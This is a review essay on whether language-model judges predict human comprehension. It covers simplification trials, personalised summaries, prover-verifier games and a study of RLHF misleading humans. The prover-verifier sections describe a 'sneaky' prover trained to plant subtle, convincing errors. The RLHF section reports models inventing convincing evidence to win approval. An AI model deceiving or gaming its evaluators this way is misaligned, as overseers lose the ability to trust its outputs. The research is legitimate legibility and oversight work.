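Some studies include parts of a comparison between model ratings and what people learn from a model's explanations. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers et al., 2026), GPT-4.1 predicted whether real learners would get the next step of a problem right, but the learners were using tutoring software, not reading the model's explanations. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), 18 computer science students read a model's explanations of what happens inside another model and then answered comprehension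 questions. No model predicted their results, and a prediction would have been hard to assess because even the novices got 95 per cent right.

Few studies in this field measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that 76 had at least assessed the quality of the teaching, often by rating the tutor's replies. Only ten had measured what people learned, and one of those had tested transfer or memory after a delay. Some of the 88 didn't set out to show that anyone learned, so the low count isn't a failure rate, but it means there is little data to check ratings against.

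Models might do better if researchers asked them to make predictions instead of giving ratings. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models read the plans of economics experiments and forecast the results, which came out after the models' training data ended. Their forecasts were substantially better than assuming no effect or the average effect of other papers. This gives some reason to try asking models to predict where a reader will get lost, although that is a different skill from forecasting how a policy changes people's behaviour.

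*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) sets three conditions for a proper test of a model's forecast of how a person will respond. The experimenter or the system must choose what the person receives, a real person must respond, and the researchers must score the model's prediction against that response. Ai and colleagues met the first two conditions. To meet the third, they could have asked each judge to predict people's average score after each set of lessons, including the experts' lessons.

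Even then, they would have had only two sets of lessons to rank. Suppose a model wrote 30 explanations instead, and 50 people took a test on each. If the share of readers who understand has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across explanations, chance differences between groups of 50 would add about 7 points of noise. A model that predicted understanding perfectly would then have a correlation of about 0.82 with the test results. A measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true one from 0.05 to 0.66, so 30 explanations is close to the minimum. If each person read five explanations on different subjects, the 1,500 tests would require 300 people, twice as many as Ai and colleagues recruited.

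## Randomised reading tests of text simplified by models

Someone who can't follow a lease or a medical article can ask a chatbot for a simpler version. This involves fewer choices than explaining a subject from scratch, because the original already contains the content. The result is also simple to test. Some people read the original, others read the rewrite, and both groups answer the same questions. These tests have produced the best evidence so far that models can make text easier to understand.

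In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google built a simplifier and tested it on thousands of readers. They used self-refinement, in which models criticise their own output and use the criticism to improve it.

### How the loop works

The loop improved a prompt, not each text separately. Guidroz and colleagues wanted one prompt that would make Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model, simplify any text well. From a starting prompt, the system repeated four steps:

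1. Gemini 1.5 Flash used the current prompt to simplify a set of 123 short texts, which averaged 62 words.
2. Gemini Ultra gave each rewrite a readability score from 1 to 10.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each rewrite with its original and listed errors in the content.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to write a better prompt.

To find errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro split the original into single claims, matched each claim to a passage in the rewrite, and looked for claims in the rewrite that had no counterpart in the original. Each type of error had a weight, such as 1 for lost detail, 2 for a missing claim and 4 for a false addition. The score that steered the loop was

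prompt score = average readability − average (sum of error weights / 10)

A missing claim therefore lowers the score by 0.2 points. If a prompt dropped five claims from every text, that loss would cancel out a one-point gain in readability. The team set the weights by their own sense of how serious each error was.

The team stopped the loop after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off, chose one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples. They had also revised Gemini Ultra's instructions to bring its readability scores closer to human judgements of 129 pairs of original and simplified texts. Those judgements were impressions of readability, so nothing in the loop measured comprehension.

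### The trial

The trial used 31 new excerpts from six subject areas. Researchers who had not seen the simplified versions wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions about each excerpt. The 4,563 participants mainly spoke English and had no background in the subject they read about. Guidroz and colleagues randomly gave them the original, the simplified text or both. Only half of the groups could see the text while answering.

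When people could see the text while answering, those who read the originals got 44.3 per cent of the questions right and those who read the simplified versions got 48.2 per cent, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Random guessing would get 20 per cent right. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, the share who did know it rose from about 30 to 35 per cent.

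Most of the gain came from biomedical research articles, where it was 14.6 points. It was 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Each subject had roughly 800 participants, so biology and literature and philosophy, the other two subjects, must have averaged a loss of about 2 points for the overall gain to be 3.9. Without the biomedical articles, the average gain would be just under 2 points. Guidroz and colleagues call the gains in finance, law, and aerospace and computer science significant, but the biomedical estimate has a margin of error of 6 points either way. With a similar margin, the ranges for all three would include zero.

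Medical text may have the most room for improvement. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* reports that people answered 82.2 per cent of questions correctly after reading medical reports simplified by ChatGPT, compared with 62.2 per cent after reading the originals. Pathology reports showed the smallest gain, 10 points, which was not statistically significant.

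The largest gain in Google's trial, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a certain disease. The right answer was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops. The original text mentions "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", while the rewrite has "widespread scarring of the lung tissue, called fibrosis". This suggests that simplification helped because readers no longer had to know that fibrosis means scarring and only had to find the word "scarring" in the text. A patient would benefit from learning what fibrosis means, but this is a smaller achievement than following an argument.

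When people couldn't look back at the text, accuracy fell by up to 9 points for both versions. The simplified texts kept their advantage of about 4 points, so the rewrites did more than make answers easier to look up.

Readers of the simplified texts rated their confidence in their answers 0.24 points higher and the questions 0.33 points easier, both on scales from −2 to 2. Confidence rose significantly in five of the six subjects, including biology and literature and philosophy, where accuracy apparently didn't improve. Guidroz and colleagues rightly warn that gains in confidence are a poor proxy for gains in comprehension.

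### What the score contributed

The trial is good evidence that the finished system works, at least on biomedical text. It doesn't show whether Gemini's readability score for a particular text predicts how well people will understand it, because the researchers never compared the two. We also can't tell how much the 824 rounds added, because no group read rewrites from the starting prompt. A one-line request to simplify the text might have done nearly as well.

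A loop like this can succeed even if the judge is unreliable on single texts. Suppose the readability score for one text is typically off by 2 points in a random direction. Averaging over 123 texts shrinks the error by a factor of about 11 (the square root of 123), to less than 0.2. The scores can then distinguish a better prompt from a worse one, even if they are nearly useless for choosing between two drafts of one explanation. However, averaging doesn't remove a consistent error. If the judge always overrates short sentences, for example, hundreds of rounds of selection will favour prompts that produce them, whether or not they help readers.

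Google could check Gemini's readability score with data it already has, by comparing the rise in the score with the rise in correct answers for each of the 31 excerpts. That is just about enough excerpts for a useful correlation.

Ardila and Kakarmath (2025) wrote in *Making complex text understandable*, Google's announcement of the system, that it could bring expert knowledge to more people "without compromising accuracy". The trial supports only part of this, because two questions per text would have missed most lost or distorted claims. Scores on some questions were lower after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues say they can't tell whether that was due to chance or distortion.

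### A harder comparison

The originals in Google's trial were fairly easy to improve on because most weren't written for the general public. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, set a higher standard by using 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a plain-language summary by a human writer. They had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, each under different instructions. The 150 readers lived in the United States and had no medical training.

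Readers rated GPT-4's summaries and the human-written ones about equally, and GPT-4's scored better on readability formulas. But readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly with the human-written summaries. When they wrote down what they remembered, there was no significant difference, and some of GPT-4's versions did slightly better. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

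Guo and colleagues also tested ten automatic scores against readers' answers. Only QAEval, which checks whether a model can answer questions from the summary, was a significant predictor. Two measures of how well the sentences fit together narrowly missed significance. Perplexity, computed with the old model GPT-2, had no clear relation to comprehension, so text that a model predicts well isn't necessarily easy for people to understand. The ten scores didn't include a clarity rating from a model prompted to act as a judge, which is the kind of score developers now use most readily.

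The readers' own ratings predicted accuracy better. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 4 to 5 points more accuracy for each of the five qualities rated, which included simplicity, coherence and background information. But readers gave these ratings after answering the questions, so a low rating may partly reflect trouble with the questions.

Many studies of simplification collect only readers' ratings. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* found in two randomised experiments, with 500 people each, that people felt they understood simplified descriptions of software-based treatments better, but it did not test whether they actually understood them better.

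### Summaries written for one reader

A newer model did better against human writers when it could first talk to the reader. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 laypeople each read summaries of six medical reviews. The reviews' authors or editors wrote the first three summaries. For each of the other three, the participant first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the review, and GPT-5.2 then used the conversation to write a summary for that person. Average comprehension was 9.03 out of 12 for the human-written summaries and 9.83 for GPT-5.2's (confidence interval for the gain, 0.21 to 1.39).

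The comparison was not randomised, and everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The chatbot's answers also gave people extra information, and the personalised summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words instead of 398. The result is encouraging for the conversation and summary combined, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of personalisation.

Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, but those who gave higher ratings did not understand more (no correlation was stronger than 0.08). This seems to conflict with the finding of Guo and colleagues, but a study of only 50 people could easily miss a true correlation of 0.3.

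Thirteen people did worse with the personalised summaries, most of them by a single point. One participant with a larger drop asked the chatbot about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, although the review had found that they made little or no difference. The participant then chose answers that contradicted the review.

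To measure the risks more broadly, Chan and colleagues had five models write further summaries, with or without information about the reader, and used GPT-5.2 to check how well the summaries were supported. On a scale where 1 means full support, GPT-5.2's own restatements of the abstract scored 0.98 without personalisation and 0.95 when the prompt included the reader's survey answers. With personalisation, the score for explanations it added fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Some of the unsupported explanations may still be true, because GPT-5.2 checked them against only five excerpts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

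Personalisation also led some of the smaller models to reinforce biases about protected groups. Qwen3-4B did this most often, in 6.5 per cent of summaries when the prompt presented the reader's profile as a first-person life story. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 produced no such summaries. These figures are rough because GPT-5.2 judged the summaries for bias, and its verdicts matched the majority of medical annotators only 60 per cent of the time.

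The automatic scores in this part of the study are for summaries that no participant read, so they are not evidence about comprehension. For the same reason, we can't say how much invented or biased content was in the summaries that helped the 50 readers.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

Google and Guo's team relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and an experiment with programming students suggests what such questions can miss. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 971 first-year students one of two sets of explanations for short recursive programs, in which a function calls itself. One set contained three general explanations that GPT-4o wrote from the same prompt. The other explained separately what the code does, the concept behind it and its goal.

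Students in both groups nearly always scored around 90 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, which left little room for either set of explanations to do better. Bernstein and colleagues found no significant differences on these questions. The three open questions, one of which asked students to compare recursion with a loop, were much harder. Students who read the varied explanations got 48, 66 and 70 per cent of answers to these questions right, compared with 40, 58 and 62 per cent for those who read the general ones.

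This advantage of about 8 points was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095). The correction is somewhat strict here, because the differences on all three questions are in the same direction and almost the same size. I consider the advantage likely but unproven. The students hardly noticed a difference. Their average ratings of helpfulness ranged only from 3.50 to 3.68 out of 5, depending on which explanations they saw.

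If the researchers had asked only multiple-choice questions, they would have concluded that the kind of explanation made no difference. A model judge that preferred the varied explanations would then have seemed wrong, even though the answers to the open questions gave some support to that preference. But open questions only work if readers are willing to write. In Google's pilot studies, many paid participants gave answers too short to mark, so the main trial used multiple choice.

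### Putting experts' knowledge into words

Simplification starts with text that an expert has written. But much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can act on it but struggle to explain it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could extract such knowledge from examples of experts at work.

The experts were mathematics tutors responding to mistakes by primary-school pupils. GPT-4o read 320 tutoring conversations, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and listed the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

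In the first of two studies, GPT-4o played the novice and wrote replies to pupils using either the guide from the interviews or the model's guide. In the second, the novices were 456 adults, after exclusions, who had no experience of tutoring maths and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. Without a guide, people scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 points with the guide from the interviews and disappeared with the model's guide.

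The title overstates this result. The model's guide scored higher than the interview guide on caring, but the two did not differ significantly in usefulness. The second step in the model's guide is to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies people wrote with it began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview guide, encouragement is only one of many options. The model's guide was easier to act on, which is a merit in an explanation, but there is little sign that it conveyed a deeper understanding of how to correct a mistake.

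A model, GPT-4o, also scored the replies. When eight experienced tutors rated 40 of them, the rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. No pupil read any of the new replies, so we don't know whether they would have improved learning as well as scores.

### Why simplifying may be easier to judge

A model judging a simplified text can compare it with the original claim by claim, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but to judge a new explanation it must first decide what the explanation should contain. That depends on what the reader already knows, which models often estimate poorly. Much of the difficulty in technical writing also comes from individual words, and a model can recognise "interstitial fibrosis" as jargon without knowing much about the reader.

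The scores from Chan and colleagues fit this account, since the models' restatements were far better supported than the explanations they added. A simplified text with no added explanations is easy to check but may not help readers much, because the additions can help most. The 38-point gain in Google's trial came from a rewrite that explained a term the original had left undefined. Readers in Guo's study understood more when they felt that a summary had supplied the necessary background.

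Checking the content also takes someone who understands the original. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), scientists from other fields compared summaries of computer science papers with GPT-4o-mini's simplified versions. They found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, but they could not be expected to notice where it had lost precision. Computer scientists who edited the simplified versions restored some of that precision, in one case changing "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". A readability formula rated the edited texts almost one grade level harder than the model's.

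Having the original text mainly helps with checking that the simplified version keeps its content. The models' poor results in the eye-tracking study suggest that reading ease is still hard to judge, even with the original available.

Even comparing a simplified text with the original can miss gaps that both share. Suppose a model simplifies the explanation of the medical test by changing "prior odds" to "the chances before the test" and "likelihood ratio" to "the strength of the evidence". The claims stay the same, so the comparison finds no errors. But neither version explains why a positive result multiplies the odds by 20, so the patient may understand every word and still be unable to work out the answer for a more common disease.

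## Training a model to be checked by a smaller model, and the trial with people

Researchers have to test readers to find out whether a model has rated an explanation's clarity correctly. The answer to an arithmetic problem is much easier to check, so in prover-verifier games a model judges correctness instead of clarity. Researchers train a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, can sort into correct and incorrect, and they compare the verifier's predictions with an answer key. They hope that solutions a weak model can check will also be easier for people to follow.

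### The original game

The idea comes from complexity theory, which asks how someone with little computing power can learn from a powerful adviser they have no reason to trust. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a way to train two neural networks, a verifier and a prover. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. Their interests therefore conflict only when the correct answer is "no".

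In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a plus sign of a particular colour. It could process only part of the grid, so it needed the prover's message to choose which part. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch most like a plus, and the verifier checked that patch and answered "no".

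Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still gave almost no false "yes" answers. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the truth, now accepted every false claim. A verifier that receives only honest advice in training can score well by accepting whatever it receives.

The result depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt and use any information in the prover's messages to reject false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages with no information about the truth. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring the prover and neither able to gain by changing strategy alone. But if the verifier commits first, before either player sees the particular problem, every equilibrium is a reliable way of checking. The verifier has to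 choose a rule that still works against the prover's best response, such as accepting only if there is a plus at the given position.

Such an equilibrium is hard to compute exactly, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn. They warned that a system deployed before it reaches an equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Later work extended the theory. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), for example, allows several provers and longer exchanges of messages.

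### Completeness and soundness

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models solving grade-school maths problems. They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones clear enough that a reader would spot any error. They trained for checkability, which has two parts. Here h(x) is the helpful prover's solution to problem x, s(x) is the solution of any other prover of the same kind, and v is the verifier's verdict, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

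- **Completeness:** for every problem, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete if the prover is always right. Language models can't achieve either perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a helpful prover that is usually correct and a verifier that is hard to fool.

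The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier commits first, this game is in equilibrium exactly when the checking is complete and sound. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching. This rules out a verifier that gives any credit to an incorrect solution, because the sneaky prover would gain by switching to that solution. It also rules out a helpful prover that gets a problem wrong, because it would gain by switching to a correct solution.

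The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. It assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of a language model. The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier is possible, which is far from obvious when the verifier is a small model.

The theorem also doesn't require the verifier to use the working. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could satisfy both conditions by ignoring the working and comparing its own answer with the prover's. The prover could then write gibberish followed by the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the verifier is too weak to produce solutions, so its size is important.

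### What happens in a round

Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. Both were also lightly trained on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. One model played both prover roles, depending on its prompt. In each role it was told to write a detailed explanation that would maximise the user's understanding, and in the sneaky role it was also told to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer.

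Kirchner and colleagues divided the problems into two halves, one for each model, and repeated these steps:

1. They collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
3. They trained a new prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's scores.
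4. They added the new prover's solutions to the collection for the next round.

The prover and verifier started each round from the same initial models. Only the collection of solutions carried over, so solutions that fooled one verifier became training data for the next.

To calculate the main reward, the researchers take several solutions to one problem, all written in the same role, and subtract the average verifier score from each score. With V′ for this centred score,

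reward = c × r × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

where c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and r is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose the verifier scores four solutions 5, 4.5, 2.5 and 0. Their average is 3, so the centred scores are 2, 1.5, −0.5 and −3. Only the first and last solutions are correct.

| Solution | Correct? | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
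|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | No | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | No | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Yes | −3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the convincing error gets the lowest reward. The fourth solution is correct but loses as many points as the unconvincing error above it, because the verifier didn't rate it as correct. In the sneaky role, the first two rewards change sign and the other two stay the same.

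This reward breaks one of the theorem's conditions, that every correct solution must earn more than every incorrect one in the helpful role. If the second solution had scored only 0.5 above average, it would have earned −0.5, more than the correct fourth solution. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that fits the theorem better, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't suit the role, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognising the style without learning much about correctness. With the main reward, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but was close to guessing in the last.

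The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. In round 3, the multiplication is right, but the solution makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gives 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. A reader can catch the first error by checking the arithmetic, but has to reread the question to catch the second.

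The verifiers became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack them, the provers generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within the allowed 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth the size of the prover. Some attacks succeeded against the smaller verifiers used in the main experiments until round 4.

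### The trial with 75 people

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover without a verifier. They rewarded it only for correct final answers, so the reward did not favour readable working. The prover became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers gave 75 contractors solutions from the starting model, two stages of the correctness-only training, and the helpful prover after each round of checkability training. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. The researchers randomised who saw which solutions and gave each person equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each model. They excluded four people who did no better than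 chance and collected 15,983 judgments, more than 200 per person.

Training a model for correctness alone made its solutions harder to judge. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. People also took longer to reach the right verdict. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where someone relying on its answers most needs to notice a mistake.

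With checkability training, people judged solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds. By the end, the helpful prover was better at maths than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. The "improved" legibility in the title is therefore an improvement over correctness-only training, not over the starting model.

Training the model to be checkable as well as correct made it less accurate than training it for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 per cent with checkability training and 80 per cent with correctness-only training. OpenAI says that checkability training kept half of the gain from correctness-only training, which would put the starting model's accuracy at around 40 per cent.

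The trial is good evidence that the checkability-trained prover was easier for people to check than the prover trained only for correctness, but weaker evidence that the verifier was responsible. The correctness-only prover, which was more accurate, may have become hard to read because it trained for longer. An earlier version of it with 60 per cent accuracy might have been just as legible as the checkable one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training it earlier, but say they know of no principled way to choose when. Comparing the two kinds of training at equal accuracy would show whether the verifier made the difference.

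The researchers also dropped about a third of the problems in each round from the trial. They wanted one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, but all 128 attempts at each of these problems were correct or all were incorrect. The results therefore apply to problems that the prover solved in some attempts but not others.

### Three results that come from a weaker pilot

All the incorrect solutions in the main trial were honest mistakes, and none came from the sneaky prover, so the trial doesn't test whether people can avoid being fooled by solutions that a model has learned to make misleading. Evidence on that question comes from an earlier pilot with 10 people and a one-minute limit. They saw the solutions in a fixed order over a month, starting with those from the first round. The researchers say the pilot was potentially flawed.

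People in the pilot caught most of the sneaky prover's errors, but fewer in later rounds. The abstract presents this decline as a sign that what fools the small verifier also fools people. That may be right, especially since the errors did become subtler, but the participants may also have grown tired or bored. Practice can't explain the decline, because it would normally make people better at the task.

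The pilot also tested solutions from a prover trained to win the verifier's approval regardless of correctness. In each round, training continued until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were right. The researchers then trained the next verifier on examples from that round. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. Fatigue could have hidden an improvement.

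If the result holds up and someone repeatedly revises an explanation to raise a model judge's score, a higher score would show only that the text suits the judge better. Google's simplification loop had some protection against this because it subtracted points for content errors, but it had no answer key.

### When the verifier is as large as the prover

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier. Training went much the same way with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. A verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size was too weak, so training became unstable and the prover wrote bad solutions. In one, it repeatedly wrote that it would "define some useful concepts" and converted people's ages into dollars.

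When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was good at maths but its solutions were hard to read. Of these experiments, this setup is the closest to self-assessment. The result suggests that a strong model's approval may do little to make text readable, even when an answer key is used to correct the model's verdicts during training.

This result is tentative because the human judgments for it come from the pilot, and because Kirchner and colleagues say they can't rule out poor tuning. They adjusted the proportions of solutions from earlier rounds only for the verifier a thousandth the size of the prover, and used the same proportions for the other sizes.

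They do suspect a real cause, though, which is that a sneaky prover can more easily reproduce and exploit the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. This fits the finding that the large verifier didn't become harder to fool over the rounds.

Another possible cause is that a large verifier can often solve a grade-school problem itself, or fill in a missing step. It then doesn't need clear working, so training does little to encourage the prover to provide it. That would be a version of the curse of knowledge. But this can be only part of the explanation, because such a verifier should also be hard to fool, and this one apparently wasn't.

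Researchers could separate the two causes by training a prover against an equally large verifier, without the sneaky role but with rewards that still depended on correctness. If the solutions were still hard to read, the sneaky prover's attacks couldn't be the reason.

Self-assessment also differs from this experiment because a model rating its own explanation has not been trained on correct and incorrect examples of the task, and nobody is optimising text to fool it. The experiment still gives a reason to prefer a weaker judge to an equally strong one, but the judge must be able to follow the subject. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures whether weaker models without this kind of training can get the right answer from a stronger model's reasoning.

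### Being able to check a solution and understanding it

Kirchner and colleagues measured how accurately the contractors judged whether a solution was correct. This tests legibility as they define it, though they say there are many other ways to measure it. They did not ask the contractors to explain a solution, answer questions about it or solve a similar problem.

A person can judge correctly without understanding. In the explanation of the medical test, for example, a reader can catch a wrong division without knowing what the likelihood ratio is for.

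Checkability training would probably improve this explanation by getting the prover to write out the division, which would make it easier for a small verifier to check. But once the verifier can tell correct versions from incorrect ones, the prover gains little by explaining what the ratio is for. The extra sentence might even make the verifier less likely to accept the explanation.

A person can also understand a solution and judge it wrongly. Kirchner and colleagues labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the key, but told the contractors to assess the whole solution. If a contractor rejected a solution with the right answer because of a faulty step, the researchers would apparently have counted that as an error.

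Using grade-school maths makes it even harder to draw conclusions about comprehension. Adults can usually solve such problems themselves, given time. The contractors lacked time, whereas a novice reading about an unfamiliar subject lacks knowledge. A short solution with one calculation per line is obviously easier to check in 45 seconds than a long one that solves the problem in several ways. That layout might help novices too, but it can't make up for concepts they have never learned.

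The trial supports the fairly narrow conclusion that training against a small verifier can keep solutions easy to check for people who already know the subject. To test whether this training also helps people understand, researchers could have children read solutions from both kinds of prover and then try a new problem of the same type. They could do the same with adults and harder mathematics.

Another limit is that the method needs known answers. Kirchner and colleagues had a correct answer for every training problem and used only one set of problems. They hope that training on many subjects would carry over to subjects without an answer key, but they didn't test this. The main question about an explanation is whether it helped the particular reader, and no existing answer key covers that.

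### Separating the solver from the writer

In these experiments, the verifier checked the prover's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer, so the prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues point out that this may have made the tax look larger than it needs to be. They suggest that one model could find the answer and another could make its working readable.

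Kim and Lee's system has a solver, trained only for correct answers, and a translator that rewrites the solver's solution. The game applies only to the translator. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier when that answer is right. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer. They prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the checking is complete and sound. Their definition of checkability, unlike Kirchner's, doesn't require the answers to be right every time.

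They used much smaller models, with Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. These are the accuracies on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator loses almost no accuracy, but the design nearly guarantees this, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8 per cent of the time. Making the translation easier to follow is harder, and Kim and Lee ran no test with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

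One of Kim and Lee's own examples shows why this isn't enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The translator's first version is wordy but adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the translation gives 42 for yesterday, calculates 126 for today, and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version has the same two steps and answers 126, which follows more smoothly from those steps than the correct answer does. This is a single example from small models, but Kim and Lee chose it to illustrate improvement.

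The 22.3 per cent for the ordinary game also isn't a reliable measure of the legibility tax, because Kim and Lee's version differs from Kirchner's in its models, training algorithm, prompts and verifier's objective. It also tells the sneaky prover the right answer and stops after four rounds. Kim and Lee add that the ordinary prover had no separate chain of thought in which to work out the answer before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of the tax. If so, letting the prover think first might recover much of the lost accuracy without a separate translator.

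### Training for people's approval

Another way to make solutions easier for people to judge is to ask people to rate them and train the model on those ratings. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to find errors. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. In the second task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was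 correct, and could write and run their own tests.

After the models were trained, people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
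| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward model, people's overall error rate on the stories rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, worse than choosing at random. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

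In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the setup, which weakened what had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the original researchers cut the stories so short during training that about 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward depended mostly on whether its answers sounded correct.

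Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at around 50 per cent in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from providing the full story.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the prompts were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have encouraged dense code. If so, it could explain some of the drop in readability that Wen and colleagues attributed to training for approval.

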